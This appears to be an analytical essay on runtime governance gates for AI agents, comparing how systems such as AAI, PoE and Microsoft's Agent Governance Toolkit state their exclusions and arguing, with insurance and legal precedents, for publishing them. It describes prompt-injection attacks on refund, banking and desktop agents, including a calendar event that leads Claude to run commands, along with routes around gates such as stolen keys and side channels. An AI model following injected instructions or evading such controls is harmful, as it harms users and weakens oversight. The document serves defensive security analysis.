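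Permitted harm is a failure of specification, not an excluded threat. Every part of the system did what the contract's author asked, so the author has to change the contract. Securing a credential or repairing an executor would not help.

A small increase in the budget can let destructive actions through. Chen replayed 360 recorded sequences of database proposals at different budgets. At 6,250 units, AAI released no destructive actions and the average loss was $227. At 6,500 units, 4 percent more, 53 percent of the sequences included a destructive action and the average loss was $947, compared with about $1,075 without a gate. The gate followed the same rules at both budgets, but only the larger budget was enough to cover the deletion.

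Stricter rules can also block useful work. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a gate for a banking agent that may pay only people the user has named or people in the account's transaction history. Without the gate, 46.5 percent of attacks succeeded. With it, no money reached the attacker in 288 tests, but in eight the agent made the injected payment to someone the user had paid before. The benchmark counts these as failed attacks, although the money went to the wrong person. Forbidding payments to past recipients would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from carrying out a request to pay a bill "like last month". The existing rule already blocked payment of one legitimate bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

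Automation makes contracts easier to write but introduces errors. NOMOS uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action, and the generated rule blocked the two lookup tools needed for authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidate rules for an airline and 13 percent for a retailer. These checks find rules that cannot work, but they can miss a working rule that allows too much. In a travel test, an attack added a calendar entry because the generated rule was weaker than the policy. This is a bug if the developer promises to enforce the written policy, but it is permitted harm if the developer promises only to enforce whatever rules the operator approves.

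The user's request can also be the weak point. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request to Sapien produces a broad contract, and that a user who asks to delete the wrong file will get that file deleted.

*AGATE* (2026) describes attacks that spread a harmful effect over several operations, each of which can be legitimate on its own. Sapien's contracts can restrict the order of calls, so if such an attack succeeds, the contract may be missing a clause. RACG rates each tool separately and cannot describe the combined danger, so the same attack is an excluded threat for RACG.

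### A rule for classifying harm

The workable rule is to classify each harmful effect separately, regardless of the attack that led to it:

1. If the gate never received the action as a proposal, the harm comes from an excluded threat and the control does not bound it.
2. If the gate received false information, the harm comes from an excluded threat when the developer had stated that an outside party must supply that information correctly. Otherwise it is a bug. Only limits that do not depend on the false information still hold.
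3. If the information was true and the contract allowed the action, it is permitted harm when a clause or limit of an existing kind would have stopped it. Otherwise it comes from an excluded threat. In both cases, the contract's other limits still apply.
4. If the contract forbade the action and it happened anyway, the cause is a bug or a compromised executor, and the operator cannot rely on the contract's limits.

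One injected complaint to a customer-service agent under AAI, with a budget of 500 units, could have any of these effects:

| Effect | Classification | What AAI bounds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a $500 refund | Covered | The whole loss, because the refund becomes a draft |
| The attacker receives a $40 refund | Permitted harm | The total, at about $383 per customer and period |
| The agent emails a customer a false promise | Excluded threat, because no AAI rule concerns whether a message is true | The number of emails, but not what they say |
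| A deletion runs because an outside supplier described it as adding data | Excluded threat if the developer had stated that assumption, otherwise a bug | Nothing, because the action needs no reserve |
| The agent finds a payment key and uses it directly | Excluded threat | Nothing |

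## How published systems state their exclusions

What a developer stated beforehand often determines whether a loss counts as a bug or as the result of an excluded threat. Chen lists AAI's security exclusions in two sentences, Rhodes and Kang number seven assumptions for PoE, and Microsoft gives its agent toolkit a page of limitations. They also differ in which threats they mention and whether they say who should deal with the rest.

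### Seven scope statements

Two of the seven systems compared here are new. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a single decision point for an agent's actions. A company's existing network, identity, device and data controls carry out its decisions. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that runs on the user's machine and allows each tool call, refuses it or asks the user to confirm it.

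In the table, "excluded" means that the system's paper puts the threat out of scope, "assumed away" means that the guarantee holds only if the threat does not occur, and "not listed" means that the threat appears in neither the threat model nor the stated exclusions. Liu and colleagues divide their Contract-Centered Architecture by owner instead of by attack, so their row shows which teams are responsible for the relevant layer.

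| System | Credential compromise | Executor compromise | Side channels | Data exfiltration | Who should cover the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAI | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Full protection excluded | "Adjacent runtime defences" |
| PoE | Assumed away for signing keys; a leaked executor credential counts in an error term | Counts in the same error term if the effect goes unrecorded | Physical channels excluded | Not listed | Operational controls, and separate defences against injection |
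| ContractWarden | Not listed | Assumed away for the kernel and control programs; partly covered for programs the agent starts | Implicit flows excluded | Partly covered, for listed files | A trusted mechanism for releasing data; otherwise nobody |
| AgentKernel | Assumed away for its own keys; partly covered for stolen agent credentials | Assumed away for the kernel; partly covered for malicious tools | Excluded | Partly covered | The deployer, for routes around the control |
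| Five-Plane | Partly covered for users' credentials | Assumed away for the decision point; partly covered for tools | Excluded | Partly covered | A named field of security for some exclusions |
| Agentao | Partly covered; a fully compromised user account is excluded | Assumed away for the runtime and its host; outside services excluded | Not listed | Partly covered | Secure tools, robust models and careful deployment |
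| Contract-Centered | Platform teams own identity | Platform teams own execution; the tests assume trusted inputs | Platform teams own isolation | A data authority owns access; platform teams own network boundaries | Groups of teams for each layer |

### Where the systems agree and disagree

Like any check, each control works only if the layer it runs on is secure. ContractWarden and AgentKernel depend on the operating system's kernel, Jin and colleagues' control depends on its own enforcement code and the host application, and Tallam's depends on the decision point. An operator who stacks several controls still has to protect the lowest layer by other means.

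The systems also all exclude judgments about whether a permitted action is wise. Zou and colleagues call a poor decision that complies with policy a reliability issue, not a security violation. Cui and colleagues do not claim that the human who marks the files chooses well. Chen's companion paper says that AAI cannot rule out strategic manipulation without further contract clauses.

The disagreement about credentials is partly a matter of vocabulary. Tallam counts stolen user credentials among the attacks the design should withstand. Someone who logs in with an employee's password must still go through the decision point, and the agent acting for them has only the permissions shared by every link in the delegation chain. AAI's exclusion matters most for keys that work without the gate, such as the executor's payment key. A system could contain the damage from a stolen login and still have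 no protection against a stolen payment key, so a claim that it covers credential compromise means little unless it specifies whose credentials.

Tallam's design and Microsoft's toolkit differ on exfiltration. Tallam's design records what an agent has read during a session, so it can block an outside message after the agent has opened a confidential document, even if policy would allow either step alone. Microsoft's toolkit evaluates each call separately, and its list of limitations includes almost the same combination as an example of what it misses. Tallam's paper offers limited evidence for its broader claim. It argues from the structure of the design, measures only the core of the decision engine, and leaves a full test with live agents to later work.

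Five of the six systems that list threats exclude at least some side channels, but the term often has a narrow meaning. Rhodes and Kang exclude physical channels, while Zou and colleagues and Tallam give timing and power consumption as examples. None of them names the choice between permitted actions, though ContractWarden's exclusion of implicit flows comes closest. A reader who takes "side channels" to mean exotic attacks on hardware could overlook an agent that reveals a fraud investigation by choosing to open help page 3.

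Few of the statements identify anyone who could confirm that the remaining work has been done. The phrase "adjacent runtime defences", for example, does not specify which defences are meant. Tallam is more specific, assigning hardware integrity to confidential computing and platform attestation, and side channels to classical systems security, but names only these fields and not who is responsible for the work. Zou and colleagues make the deployer responsible for closing routes around the control, such as a leftover credential.

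Liu and colleagues go furthest, assigning responsibility for the agent's business behaviour to a product owner and for the physical execution of its work to platform, cloud, reliability, security and operations teams. This division is still too broad for a specific threat such as a leaked key, which each of the five teams could reasonably expect another to handle.

### Microsoft's announcement and its limitations page

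Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026 as free software that checks agents' actions against policy rules. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* places the toolkit between an agent's MCP client and the tool servers, so it would not check what a malicious server such as postmark-mcp does itself.

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* calls the toolkit the first to address all ten risks on a list for AI agents published by OWASP, a software security nonprofit. In a one-line summary attached to the announcement, Microsoft promises "OS-level security". As of 18 May 2026, *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, part of the project's documentation, described gaps that qualify several of the announcement's claims.

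| Announcement | Limitations page |
|---|---|
| "OS-level security" | Application-layer middleware, not kernel or hardware isolation |
| A classifier of intent addresses goal hijacking | The toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning |
| Majority voting across models addresses memory poisoning | It does not verify the source of retrieved documents or track which ones influenced a decision |
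| Cryptographic identities address identity abuse | It does not track which keys an agent holds or revoke them between tasks |
| Security is the default | If no policies are loaded, every action is allowed |
| Latency below 0.1 milliseconds | 5 to 50 milliseconds for each interaction between agents in a distributed system |

The term "OS-level" could easily lead a reader of the one-line summary to expect isolation that the toolkit does not provide. An operating system's kernel is protected from the programs it controls, but Zou and colleagues point out that the toolkit's policy engine shares a process with the agent. The term is understandable as an analogy, since the announcement compares the policy engine to a kernel and borrows the idea of privilege levels from processors.

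The claim about the ten risks is true in the sense that Microsoft matches each risk with a feature, but that feature does not necessarily stop the attack. The announcement also describes the enforcement as deterministic, but the feature for goal hijacking is a classifier that has to judge intent, and it can be wrong even if it gives the same answer every time.

Microsoft's latency figure accurately measures the time the policy engine takes to evaluate its rules. For one agent in one process, that is the whole overhead. When agents on different machines exchange messages, the toolkit also has to verify signatures (1 to 3 milliseconds), make network trips (1 to 10 milliseconds) and perform a handshake on first contact (10 to 50 milliseconds). The total is at least 50 times the advertised figure. Similarly, the gate's decision accounted for only 1.1 of the roughly 2.7 milliseconds that PoE added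 to a run, and recording and sealing events took most of the rest.

maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure* reports another figure from the project's own description. In Microsoft's red-team tests, safety instructions in the prompt left a policy-violation rate of 26.67 percent, while the toolkit's enforcement reduced it to zero. This supports putting rules in code. But if a violation means a call that the policy forbids, a working policy engine should score zero by design. The score would not count an agent that reads a customer list and posts it to a public channel through two permitted calls, which is Microsoft's own example of a gap.

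The default setting is the most worrying item on the limitations page. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policies, every action goes through while the dashboard still shows the status "governed". Microsoft can fairly state as an assumption that the operator will load the rules, but the dashboard is part of the toolkit, so its misleading status makes more sense as a bug than as an exclusion. Microsoft recommends a strict mode that refuses any action not explicitly permitted, and said it was building a startup warning.

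Microsoft deserves credit for publishing these limits, with concrete examples of what can go wrong, measures that operators can take now and, for many gaps, what the developers plan to build. It credits outside critics with identifying three of the gaps and recommends other layers by name, including Azure AI Content Safety for filtering text, and containers and network policies for isolation. In the announcement, Microsoft also warns that no security layer is a "silver bullet". The problem is that the summary makes the broad claim without the details that qualify it, which are in the documentation. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit* lists release notes for version 4.0.0, which came after the May text, so Microsoft may since have closed some of the gaps.

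### The older model: Security Targets

The Common Criteria, an international standard since 1999 for evaluating the security of computer products, require a more systematic statement. The vendor writes a Security Target, which in its full form lists the threats to the assets that need protection, the security policies that apply and the assumptions about the product's environment. It then sets objectives for the product and for its environment.

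The vendor has to trace every threat, policy and assumption to at least one objective and explain why the objectives are sufficient. An assumption can trace only to an objective for the environment, so a vendor cannot simply assume that its own product works. One of AAI's exclusions might look like this in a Security Target:

- **Threat:** a thief uses the executor's payment key to issue refunds.
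- **Assumption:** only the executor can use the key.
- **Objective for the environment:** the operator stores the key in a vault that only the executor can open.

Chen names the threat, and his design implies the assumption, but he does not set an objective describing how the operator can make the assumption true.

Evaluators assume that the product's environment meets the objectives stated in the Security Target, and do not inspect every customer's installation. A company can therefore buy a certified product and use it where an assumption is false. The standard also does not require the vendor to estimate the resulting loss, name the person responsible at the customer's company or explain how anyone would notice the failure.

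### A scope statement for the refund agent

A scope statement for a deployed agent can include those details. Suppose a merchant runs its refund agent under AAI with a budget of 500 units per customer per period. The payment service separately caps the merchant's total refunds at $5,000 per calendar day. Every day at noon, someone compares the payment service's records with the gate's log.

The statement would begin with the guarantee that, without human approval, the gate releases at most $383 in refunds to any one customer in a period. It would then list what the guarantee does not cover.

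| Threat | Assumption that fails | Possible loss | Defence and owner | How failure would be noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the payment key without the gate | Only the executor can use the key | $10,000 before the next comparison | Key vault and daily cap; head of payments | A refund has no match in the gate's log |
| Someone signs false capability tokens | Only the gate can use its signing key | $10,000 before the next comparison | Signing key in dedicated hardware; head of security | The budget ledger has no matching deduction |
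| The refund tool pays more than the gate approved | The tool carries out requests exactly | $10,000 before the next comparison | Code review and daily cap; lead developer for payments | The amounts in the two records differ |
| The agent emails customer records to a stranger | Every recipient may see the data | Up to 200 records a day, the agent's reading limit | Recipient check on outgoing email; head of email systems | A daily review finds an address that matches no order |
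| The agent reveals a secret through its choice of web pages | Outside websites learn nothing from the agent's requests | The fraud status of any customer the agent serves | None; head of customer service accepts the risk | It probably would not be |

A thief with a stolen key can take twice the daily cap because the records are compared at noon but the cap resets at midnight. A thief who starts just after noon can take $5,000 before midnight and another $5,000 before the next comparison. Comparing the records at midnight would halve the loss if someone blocked the key at once. Hourly comparisons would not reduce it further, because a thief can take $5,000 within minutes. Only a lower cap would do that, and the head of payments controls the cap.

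An operator can notice some failures before any money is lost. In the earlier example, a policy service reports a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $42. The monitor built by Xiao and colleagues can withhold that false result from the agent if the contract's assumption, as written, rules out such a limit. The operator gets no such warning when a key is stolen, so the merchant has to rely on the payment records.

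The side-channel row lists no defence. Omitting the row would make the statement look stronger, but the head of customer service could not then decide whether the agent needs access to fraud investigations at all.

### When two layers rely on each other

Naming an owner helps only if the owner has agreed to do the work. Suppose the gate's developers exclude exfiltration and name the company's email filter as the defence, but the email team has exempted the refund agent from the filter because a gate already approves its messages. Both decisions are documented and look reasonable separately, but an email containing the customer table would pass the gate, which checks only its reserve, and skip the filter.

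Formal guarantees can depend on each other in the same way. A gate might promise to block every unauthorised action as long as the company's key vault keeps keys away from the agent. The vault might promise to keep keys away from the agent as long as the gate blocks every unauthorised request for one. Let G mean that the gate keeps its promise and V that the vault does. The two scope statements then amount to:

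V → G and G → V

Both statements are true whether both promises hold or neither does, so an auditor who finds the documents accurate and consistent still does not know whether the system is secure.

Two layers can safely depend on each other if the agent starts without a key and each layer's promise about the next step requires only that the other layer has kept its promise so far. Neither layer can then be the first to fail, so by induction both promises hold throughout the run. The argument fails if the agent has a key from the start, perhaps because a customer pasted one into a support ticket.

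A system may also leave a threat to other defences that also exclude it. An operator might run AAI on top of AgentKernel, hoping that AgentKernel is one of Chen's adjacent defences. AgentKernel would help against malicious tools, but Zou and colleagues exclude side channels too. Adding the Five-Plane architecture would not cover side channels either, because Tallam leaves them to classical systems security.

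An operator can look for such gaps by tracing each excluded threat to the layer that should cover it and reading that layer's scope statement. If that layer also excludes the threat, the operator repeats the check on the next layer responsible. The search should end at a defence whose owner confirms that it covers the threat, or at a person who has accepted the risk. If it returns to a layer already checked, the layers are relying on each other, and someone has to show that at least one layer's guarantee holds without assuming the others.

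## The argument for stating exclusions openly

An operator can look for gaps between layers of defence only if someone has written down what each layer leaves out. Chen treats writing this down as part of building a control. In his account, AAI's stress tests define "underwriting exclusions and contract requirements, not marketing claims of universal safety". An underwriting exclusion is a cause of loss that an insurance policy does not cover.

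A named-perils property insurance policy covers only losses from the causes it lists, such as fire or theft, while an all-risks policy covers losses from any cause it does not exclude. AAI's guarantee resembles a named-perils policy because it covers only the extra losses from actions the gate has admitted. If a vendor advertises such a control as "security for AI agents", an operator may assume it works like an all-risks policy with no exclusions.

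### Premises and an example

The argument for stating exclusions has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Operators choose their other defences partly by what they believe a control covers.
2. The designer of a control knows its assumptions better than operators do.
3. An exclusion that the designer does not state can therefore leave a threat with no defence.
4. Operators can test a stated exclusion and make someone responsible for it.
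5. Designers should therefore state exclusions where they state the guarantee.

The conclusion also requires that publishing exclusions does more good than harm, which several of the objections deny.

Suppose a merchant is considering a key vault for its refund agent. The chance that someone steals the payment key in a given year is 5 percent, the loss would be $10,000, and a vault that prevents the theft costs $200 a year. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10,000 = $500 a year, so the vault is worth buying. But a merchant who is 80 percent confident that the gate already stops stolen keys would estimate the expected loss at (1 − 0.8) × 500 = $100 and not buy the vault. Anyone more than 60 percent confident in the gate would make the same choice. This false belief costs the merchant an expected 500 − 200 = $300 a year, and one sentence stating that the gate does not stop stolen keys could correct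 it.

Where a paper states its exclusions matters because many people read only a summary. Chen states them soon after the guarantee in the body of the paper but omits them from the abstract. The abstract includes the result that AAI prevented all realised loss at a low budget in tests with three models, but not the fact that the models had no database credentials.

### What designers know and what operators know

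An operator may know more about the risks than the designer does. Chen cannot know whether a particular merchant has left a payment key in a configuration file, or whether its staff issue refunds with the same key as the agent. The merchant can find out, but has little reason to check unless it has been told that the guarantee depends on exclusive use of the key.

Designers also overlook things, so no list of exclusions will be complete. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* asks readers to report any limitation it does not list. A long list can also mislead, because a reader may assume that the control protects against every threat not listed. A designer can reduce this risk by stating the guarantee narrowly, adding that it covers nothing else, and listing the excluded threats that operators are most likely to think it covers.

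Assumptions can also change after an operator has checked them. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds agent systems, argues that the July 2026 revision of MCP moved the work of enforcing security from the protocol to the companies that use it. Kale warns that these companies may inherit weaknesses that their network tools cannot detect. The four main MCP software kits supported the revision by the end of its first day. A merchant's account of who covers what could therefore have been accurate in early July and wrong in August, so a scope statement needs a date and the version numbers of the software it describes.

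### Silence in insurance

Insurers have had to deal with unstated exclusions on a large scale. Many older property policies did not mention cyberattacks, so neither insurers nor policyholders could be sure whether the policies covered cyberattack damage. The industry calls this "silent cyber" cover.

Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers sell cover, decided to end the practice. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) required every policy that started on or after 1 January 2020 and covered damage to a customer's own property to either affirm or exclude cyber cover. The rule applied to all-risks and named-perils policies, and to accidents such as lost data as well as attacks. If local law prevented an insurer from changing the wording, the insurer had to assume that it was covering cyber losses when it calculated its exposure. Liability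 insurance and reinsurance followed in later phases, which ended in July 2021 (Lloyd's, 2022).

An operator can adapt the rule for wording that cannot be changed. The insurer had to assume the answer that was worse for itself. An operator would likewise assume that a control does not cover a threat when there is no statement either way.

The lawsuit between the drug company Merck and its insurers shows how expensive an unclear exclusion can be. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through updates to Ukrainian accounting software that Merck used. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total. Reinsurance News (2024) reports that Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion.

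Merck held 26 all-risks policies that expressly covered the corruption of computer data but excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya, and the insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will. In May 2023, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey rejected that reading in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company*. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to an attack on a civilian supplier of accounting software. The eight insurers still in the case were disputing about $699 million, or just under 40 percent of Merck's total cover.

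The court did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguity in the customer's favour, and the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. The trial judge had also noted that the insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common but had barely changed the wording for many years. The state's Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, but the parties reached a confidential settlement in January 2024, before it ruled (Insurance Journal, *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*, 2024).

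Merck's policies contained an exclusion that both sides had accepted, but its wording did not clearly describe the event. The phrase "hidden side channels" has the same weakness in a scope statement. An example beside each exclusion would help more than a longer list of technical terms.

An insurer may have to pay a claim if its wording is vague, as the Merck ruling shows, so it has a reason to write clearly. The designer of an agent's gate has less reason to correct a false impression, because if a thief bypasses the gate, the loss falls first on the merchant and the designer may lose nothing. This strengthens the case for giving designers a duty to correct false impressions.

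The history of silent cyber shows that a major market considered silence harmful enough to forbid, but not how many losses or lawsuits the rule prevented. Clear wording was also hard to produce. The LMA, the association of insurers at Lloyd's, supported the aim in *The Challenges of Affirmative Cyber Language* (2019) but found that wording to grant cyber cover raised "significant difficulties". By December 2022, Lloyd's had more than 300 cyber clauses in its library of policy wordings.

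Insurers now face a similar problem with AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes uncertainty across several kinds of policy that neither mention nor exclude AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are starting to define their AI cover, more often by excluding risks than by explicitly covering them. The remedy for silent cyber may not transfer easily to AI. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* suggests the risk may be too different, and an expert named Hopkins told Insurance Day that AI often amplifies traditional risks, which makes a broad exclusion hard to apply. "Loss caused by AI" could describe a car crash, a bad hiring decision or a data leak. Exclusions for a contract-level control are easier to write because they concern specific events, such as someone using the payment key without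 going through the gate.

### Whether anyone reads the statement

A published exclusion does not help an operator who never sees it. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

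People pay more attention to a short label that they see while choosing a product. Researchers have tested this with security labels for connected devices such as cameras and smart televisions:

- Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of IoT Security Labelling on Consumer Product Choice and Willingness to Pay*, asked people to choose between devices that differed in label, price and functions. Participants were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, except when the label implied weak security.
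- Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2021) showed label entries to 1,371 people. Participants generally recognised the entries that signalled more risk, such as the sale of their data, but did not always become less willing to buy the device.
- In a 2023 study with 180 people, the same researchers gave participants a financial reason to answer honestly. They would pay significantly more for better security and privacy practices, but they placed the least value on multi-factor login, mainly because it is inconvenient.

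These experiments support using labels instead of fine print, but they only indirectly support scope statements for agents. The researchers showed the label to every participant, so the results do not show how many shoppers would notice it. The participants were consumers choosing gadgets, whereas a company that deploys an agent may have a security team whose job includes reading the documentation. One careful reader at a consultancy or an insurer can also warn many operators.

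Software can check some exclusions even if nobody reads them. When the refund agent starts, for example, the control could try to reach the payment service directly from the agent's environment and refuse to run if the connection succeeds. It could also prompt the operator to name a person responsible for the payment key. The connection test would find an open network route but not a copy of the key on someone else's laptop, and a hurried operator might enter any name. Both measures would still reach people who would never open a limitations page.

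### Whether publication helps attackers

A list of exclusions might help attackers find weaknesses, but a control whose safety depends on hiding its exclusions is badly designed. This is the usual answer, and it applies a principle from Kerckhoffs (1883), who wrote in *La cryptographie militaire* that a military cipher must remain secure even if the system falls into enemy hands. Only the key should need to stay secret, because an army can replace a key much more easily than a whole cipher.

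Stating general exclusions gives attackers little new information. They already know that a stolen key may open an account, and the attackers who took Drift's tokens did not need a scope statement to know how to use them. But operators may well assume that the gate protects against stolen keys.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer should not rely on secrecy for security, but that does not make every detail safe to publish. For instance, the merchant's scope statement lists the daily refund cap, the hour when someone compares the records, and an undefended leak, all of which a thief could use. The designer can publish the general exclusions, while the merchant shares the details of its deployment only with the people who need them.

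Publishing an unfixed flaw requires more caution than stating a general exclusion, because a working attack can help many people who could not have found it themselves. Researchers therefore often give a vendor time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* argues for publishing anyway when a vendor does not act, and calls full disclosure "the only protection left". Publication can protect users if they can stop using the affected feature, but if they have no alternative, it mainly helps attackers.

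The merchant's numbers can combine the objections about readers and attackers. Let r be the share of operators who read the exclusion and buy the vault, and let Δ be the increase in the yearly chance of theft that publication causes. Readers each save $300 a year. Everyone else loses an extra 10,000 × Δ on average. The benefit per operator is:

300r − 10,000 × (1 − r) × Δ

| Share of operators who read and act | Rise in the yearly chance of theft at which publication stops paying |
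|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.006 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.75 percentage points |
| 50% | 3 percentage points |

If only two operators in 1,000 read the statement, as with licence agreements, even a tiny increase in thefts would cancel the benefit. If 20 percent read it, publication does more good than harm unless it raises the chance of theft from 5 percent to more than 5.75 percent. A general exclusion is unlikely to raise it that much, but instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw easily could. Because the benefit grows with the share of operators who read the statement, a designer who fears helping attackers has a further reason to make the exclusion prominent.

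### When a vendor says "outside our threat model"

Exclusions can also help a vendor avoid responsibility. This was the central issue in a February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the browser security company LayerX over Claude Desktop Extensions. These extensions are packaged MCP servers that connect Anthropic's desktop assistant to other software on the user's computer.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes how a single calendar event could let an attacker run code on a user's machine. A user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude followed instructions hidden in one event, using another extension that could run commands. The extensions run outside any sandbox with the user's full privileges. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and counted 50 affected extensions.

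Anthropic decided not to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company argued that users choose which servers to install and what permissions to grant them, and that the attack works only if the user has allowed the tools to run without asking. Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* partly supports this position, since Claude Desktop cannot run code as installed and the user has to enable both the calendar and the tool that executes commands.

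Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, replied that AI tools need deep access to be useful, but that their providers do not see themselves as responsible when something goes wrong. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that states who handles each layer of security. CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) found that nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the facts. The argument was over whether vendors should ship secure products or customers should configure them securely.

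Anthropic is right that users made the choices that exposed them, and a severity score does not measure how many users made both choices. But users can permit two tools without making an informed decision about combining them. A person who lets Claude read a calendar and separately lets it run commands may not realise that anyone who can send a calendar invitation can now run commands too. Anthropic can see this more easily than most of its users, and it could warn them when they enable the second tool. If users first learn of an exclusion from a reply to a bug report, it is too late to influence what they install.

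Anthropic took a similar position in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that researchers at OX Security found a weakness in the official MCP software kits that could affect up to 200,000 servers. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected".

Software maintainers have a legitimate complaint about some AI-written security reports. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* describes reports that ignore a program's threat model and invent conditions under which even correct behaviour is dangerous. If a function's documentation requires trusted input, an attack that begins by giving it hostile input does not reveal a bug in the function. A public threat model lets maintainers reject such reports quickly and lets outsiders check whether the rejection is fair.

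Vendors can also respond to a reported gap by changing the product, its assumptions or its documentation. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of each from one set of findings presented at the Black Hat security conference. Anthropic released several patches for Claude Code. Google changed which inputs Gemini CLI trusts when it runs without a person present. OpenAI strengthened its workflows and documented that the AGENTS.md instruction file is an untrusted input.

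The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also says that developers, deployers and users share responsibility for securing agents, but this does not establish who is responsible in a particular case. A designer can fairly exclude only what somebody else can control. For example, a merchant can keep its payment key in a vault, so AAI's designer can reasonably leave that to the merchant. If only the designer can prevent a failure, excluding it leaves the threat without a defence.

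### Candour about a weak control

A control may stop few of the attacks that matter even if its designer is honest about its exclusions. Suppose 30 percent of a merchant's expected losses come from actions that pass through the gate, and the gate prevents 95 percent of those losses. It then reduces total losses by 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5 percent, and even a perfect gate would reduce them by only 30 percent. The designer could truthfully advertise a 95 percent success rate and publish every exclusion, and the merchant would still face 71.5 percent of its original expected losses.

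The real share for deployed agents is unknown. Several of the known incidents, including the Drift thefts and the malicious postmark-mcp package, took routes that AAI excludes. But security incident reports are more likely to cover dramatic thefts by outsiders, and an agent that mistakenly refunds too much may never be reported. A gate could be well worth having for those everyday mistakes even if it would not have stopped any of the famous attacks.

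This objection limits what a list of exclusions can prove, but it is not a reason to hide the list. A merchant who sees the exclusions can compare them with its own past losses and decide that a key vault should come first. Without them, the merchant would have only the 95 percent figure to judge by. Designers can make the comparison easier by naming, for each excluded threat, a real incident that the controls would not have stopped.

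### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes close to requiring a list of exclusions. It applies to most software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. From that date, manufacturers must tell users:

- the product's intended purpose, including the security environment the manufacturer provides
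- its essential functions and security properties
- any known or foreseeable circumstance, in normal use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks

A leaked payment key that defeats a refund control would plausibly count as such a circumstance, though courts have not yet interpreted the duty. A manufacturer that breaches the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

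Separately, since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning of it, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and inform affected users. This duty concerns flaws in the product, so a theft that uses a merchant's own leaked key may not trigger it. The act also exempts free software supplied outside a business, which would include many research prototypes.

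US federal law has no equivalent general duty to list a product's security limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies on a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising "end-to-end" encryption, which should mean that only the people in a meeting can read its contents, while keeping keys that could unlock them. Zoom settled the case. The claim was misleading because it implied that the encryption kept Zoom from reading meetings, which it did not.

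The FTC's case against D-Link, a maker of routers and internet cameras, shows that a company's legal exposure can depend on what it has claimed about its security. The agency sued in 2017, alleging that D-Link promised "advanced network security" but left well-known flaws in its products. A judge dismissed the claim that the weak security was unfair in itself, because the FTC had not identified actual harm to consumers. The judge let some of the claims about misleading statements proceed, and D-Link settled in 2019, agreeing to a security programme.

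The FTC has also distinguished half-truths from complete silence. In *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel when someone opened the tank, it treated a failure to mention the danger as potentially unfair but not deceptive. A seller deceives when its statements create a false impression that it doesn't correct.

Two duties follow from this distinction, and the difference shows in what the refund agent's designer might publish:

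| Published claim | Misleading? | States the exclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| "No customer can receive more than $383 without human approval" | Yes, because a thief with the key can pay more | No |
| "The gate releases at most $383 per customer and period without human approval" | No | No |
| The same, followed by "Someone with the payment key can issue refunds without the gate" | No | Yes |

The duty not to mislead is easy to defend, and it applies to a free prototype as much as to a commercial product. A designer can meet it by making the second claim, even though many readers would not notice what the phrase "the gate releases" excludes.

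The stronger duty to add the third sentence is well founded when the designer knows of the threat, a reasonable operator would expect the control to stop it, and the operator could do something about it. Stolen keys meet all three conditions for a refund agent. An obscure hardware attack fails the second, because no merchant expects a refund gate to stop it, and listing it would make the sentence about stolen keys harder to find.
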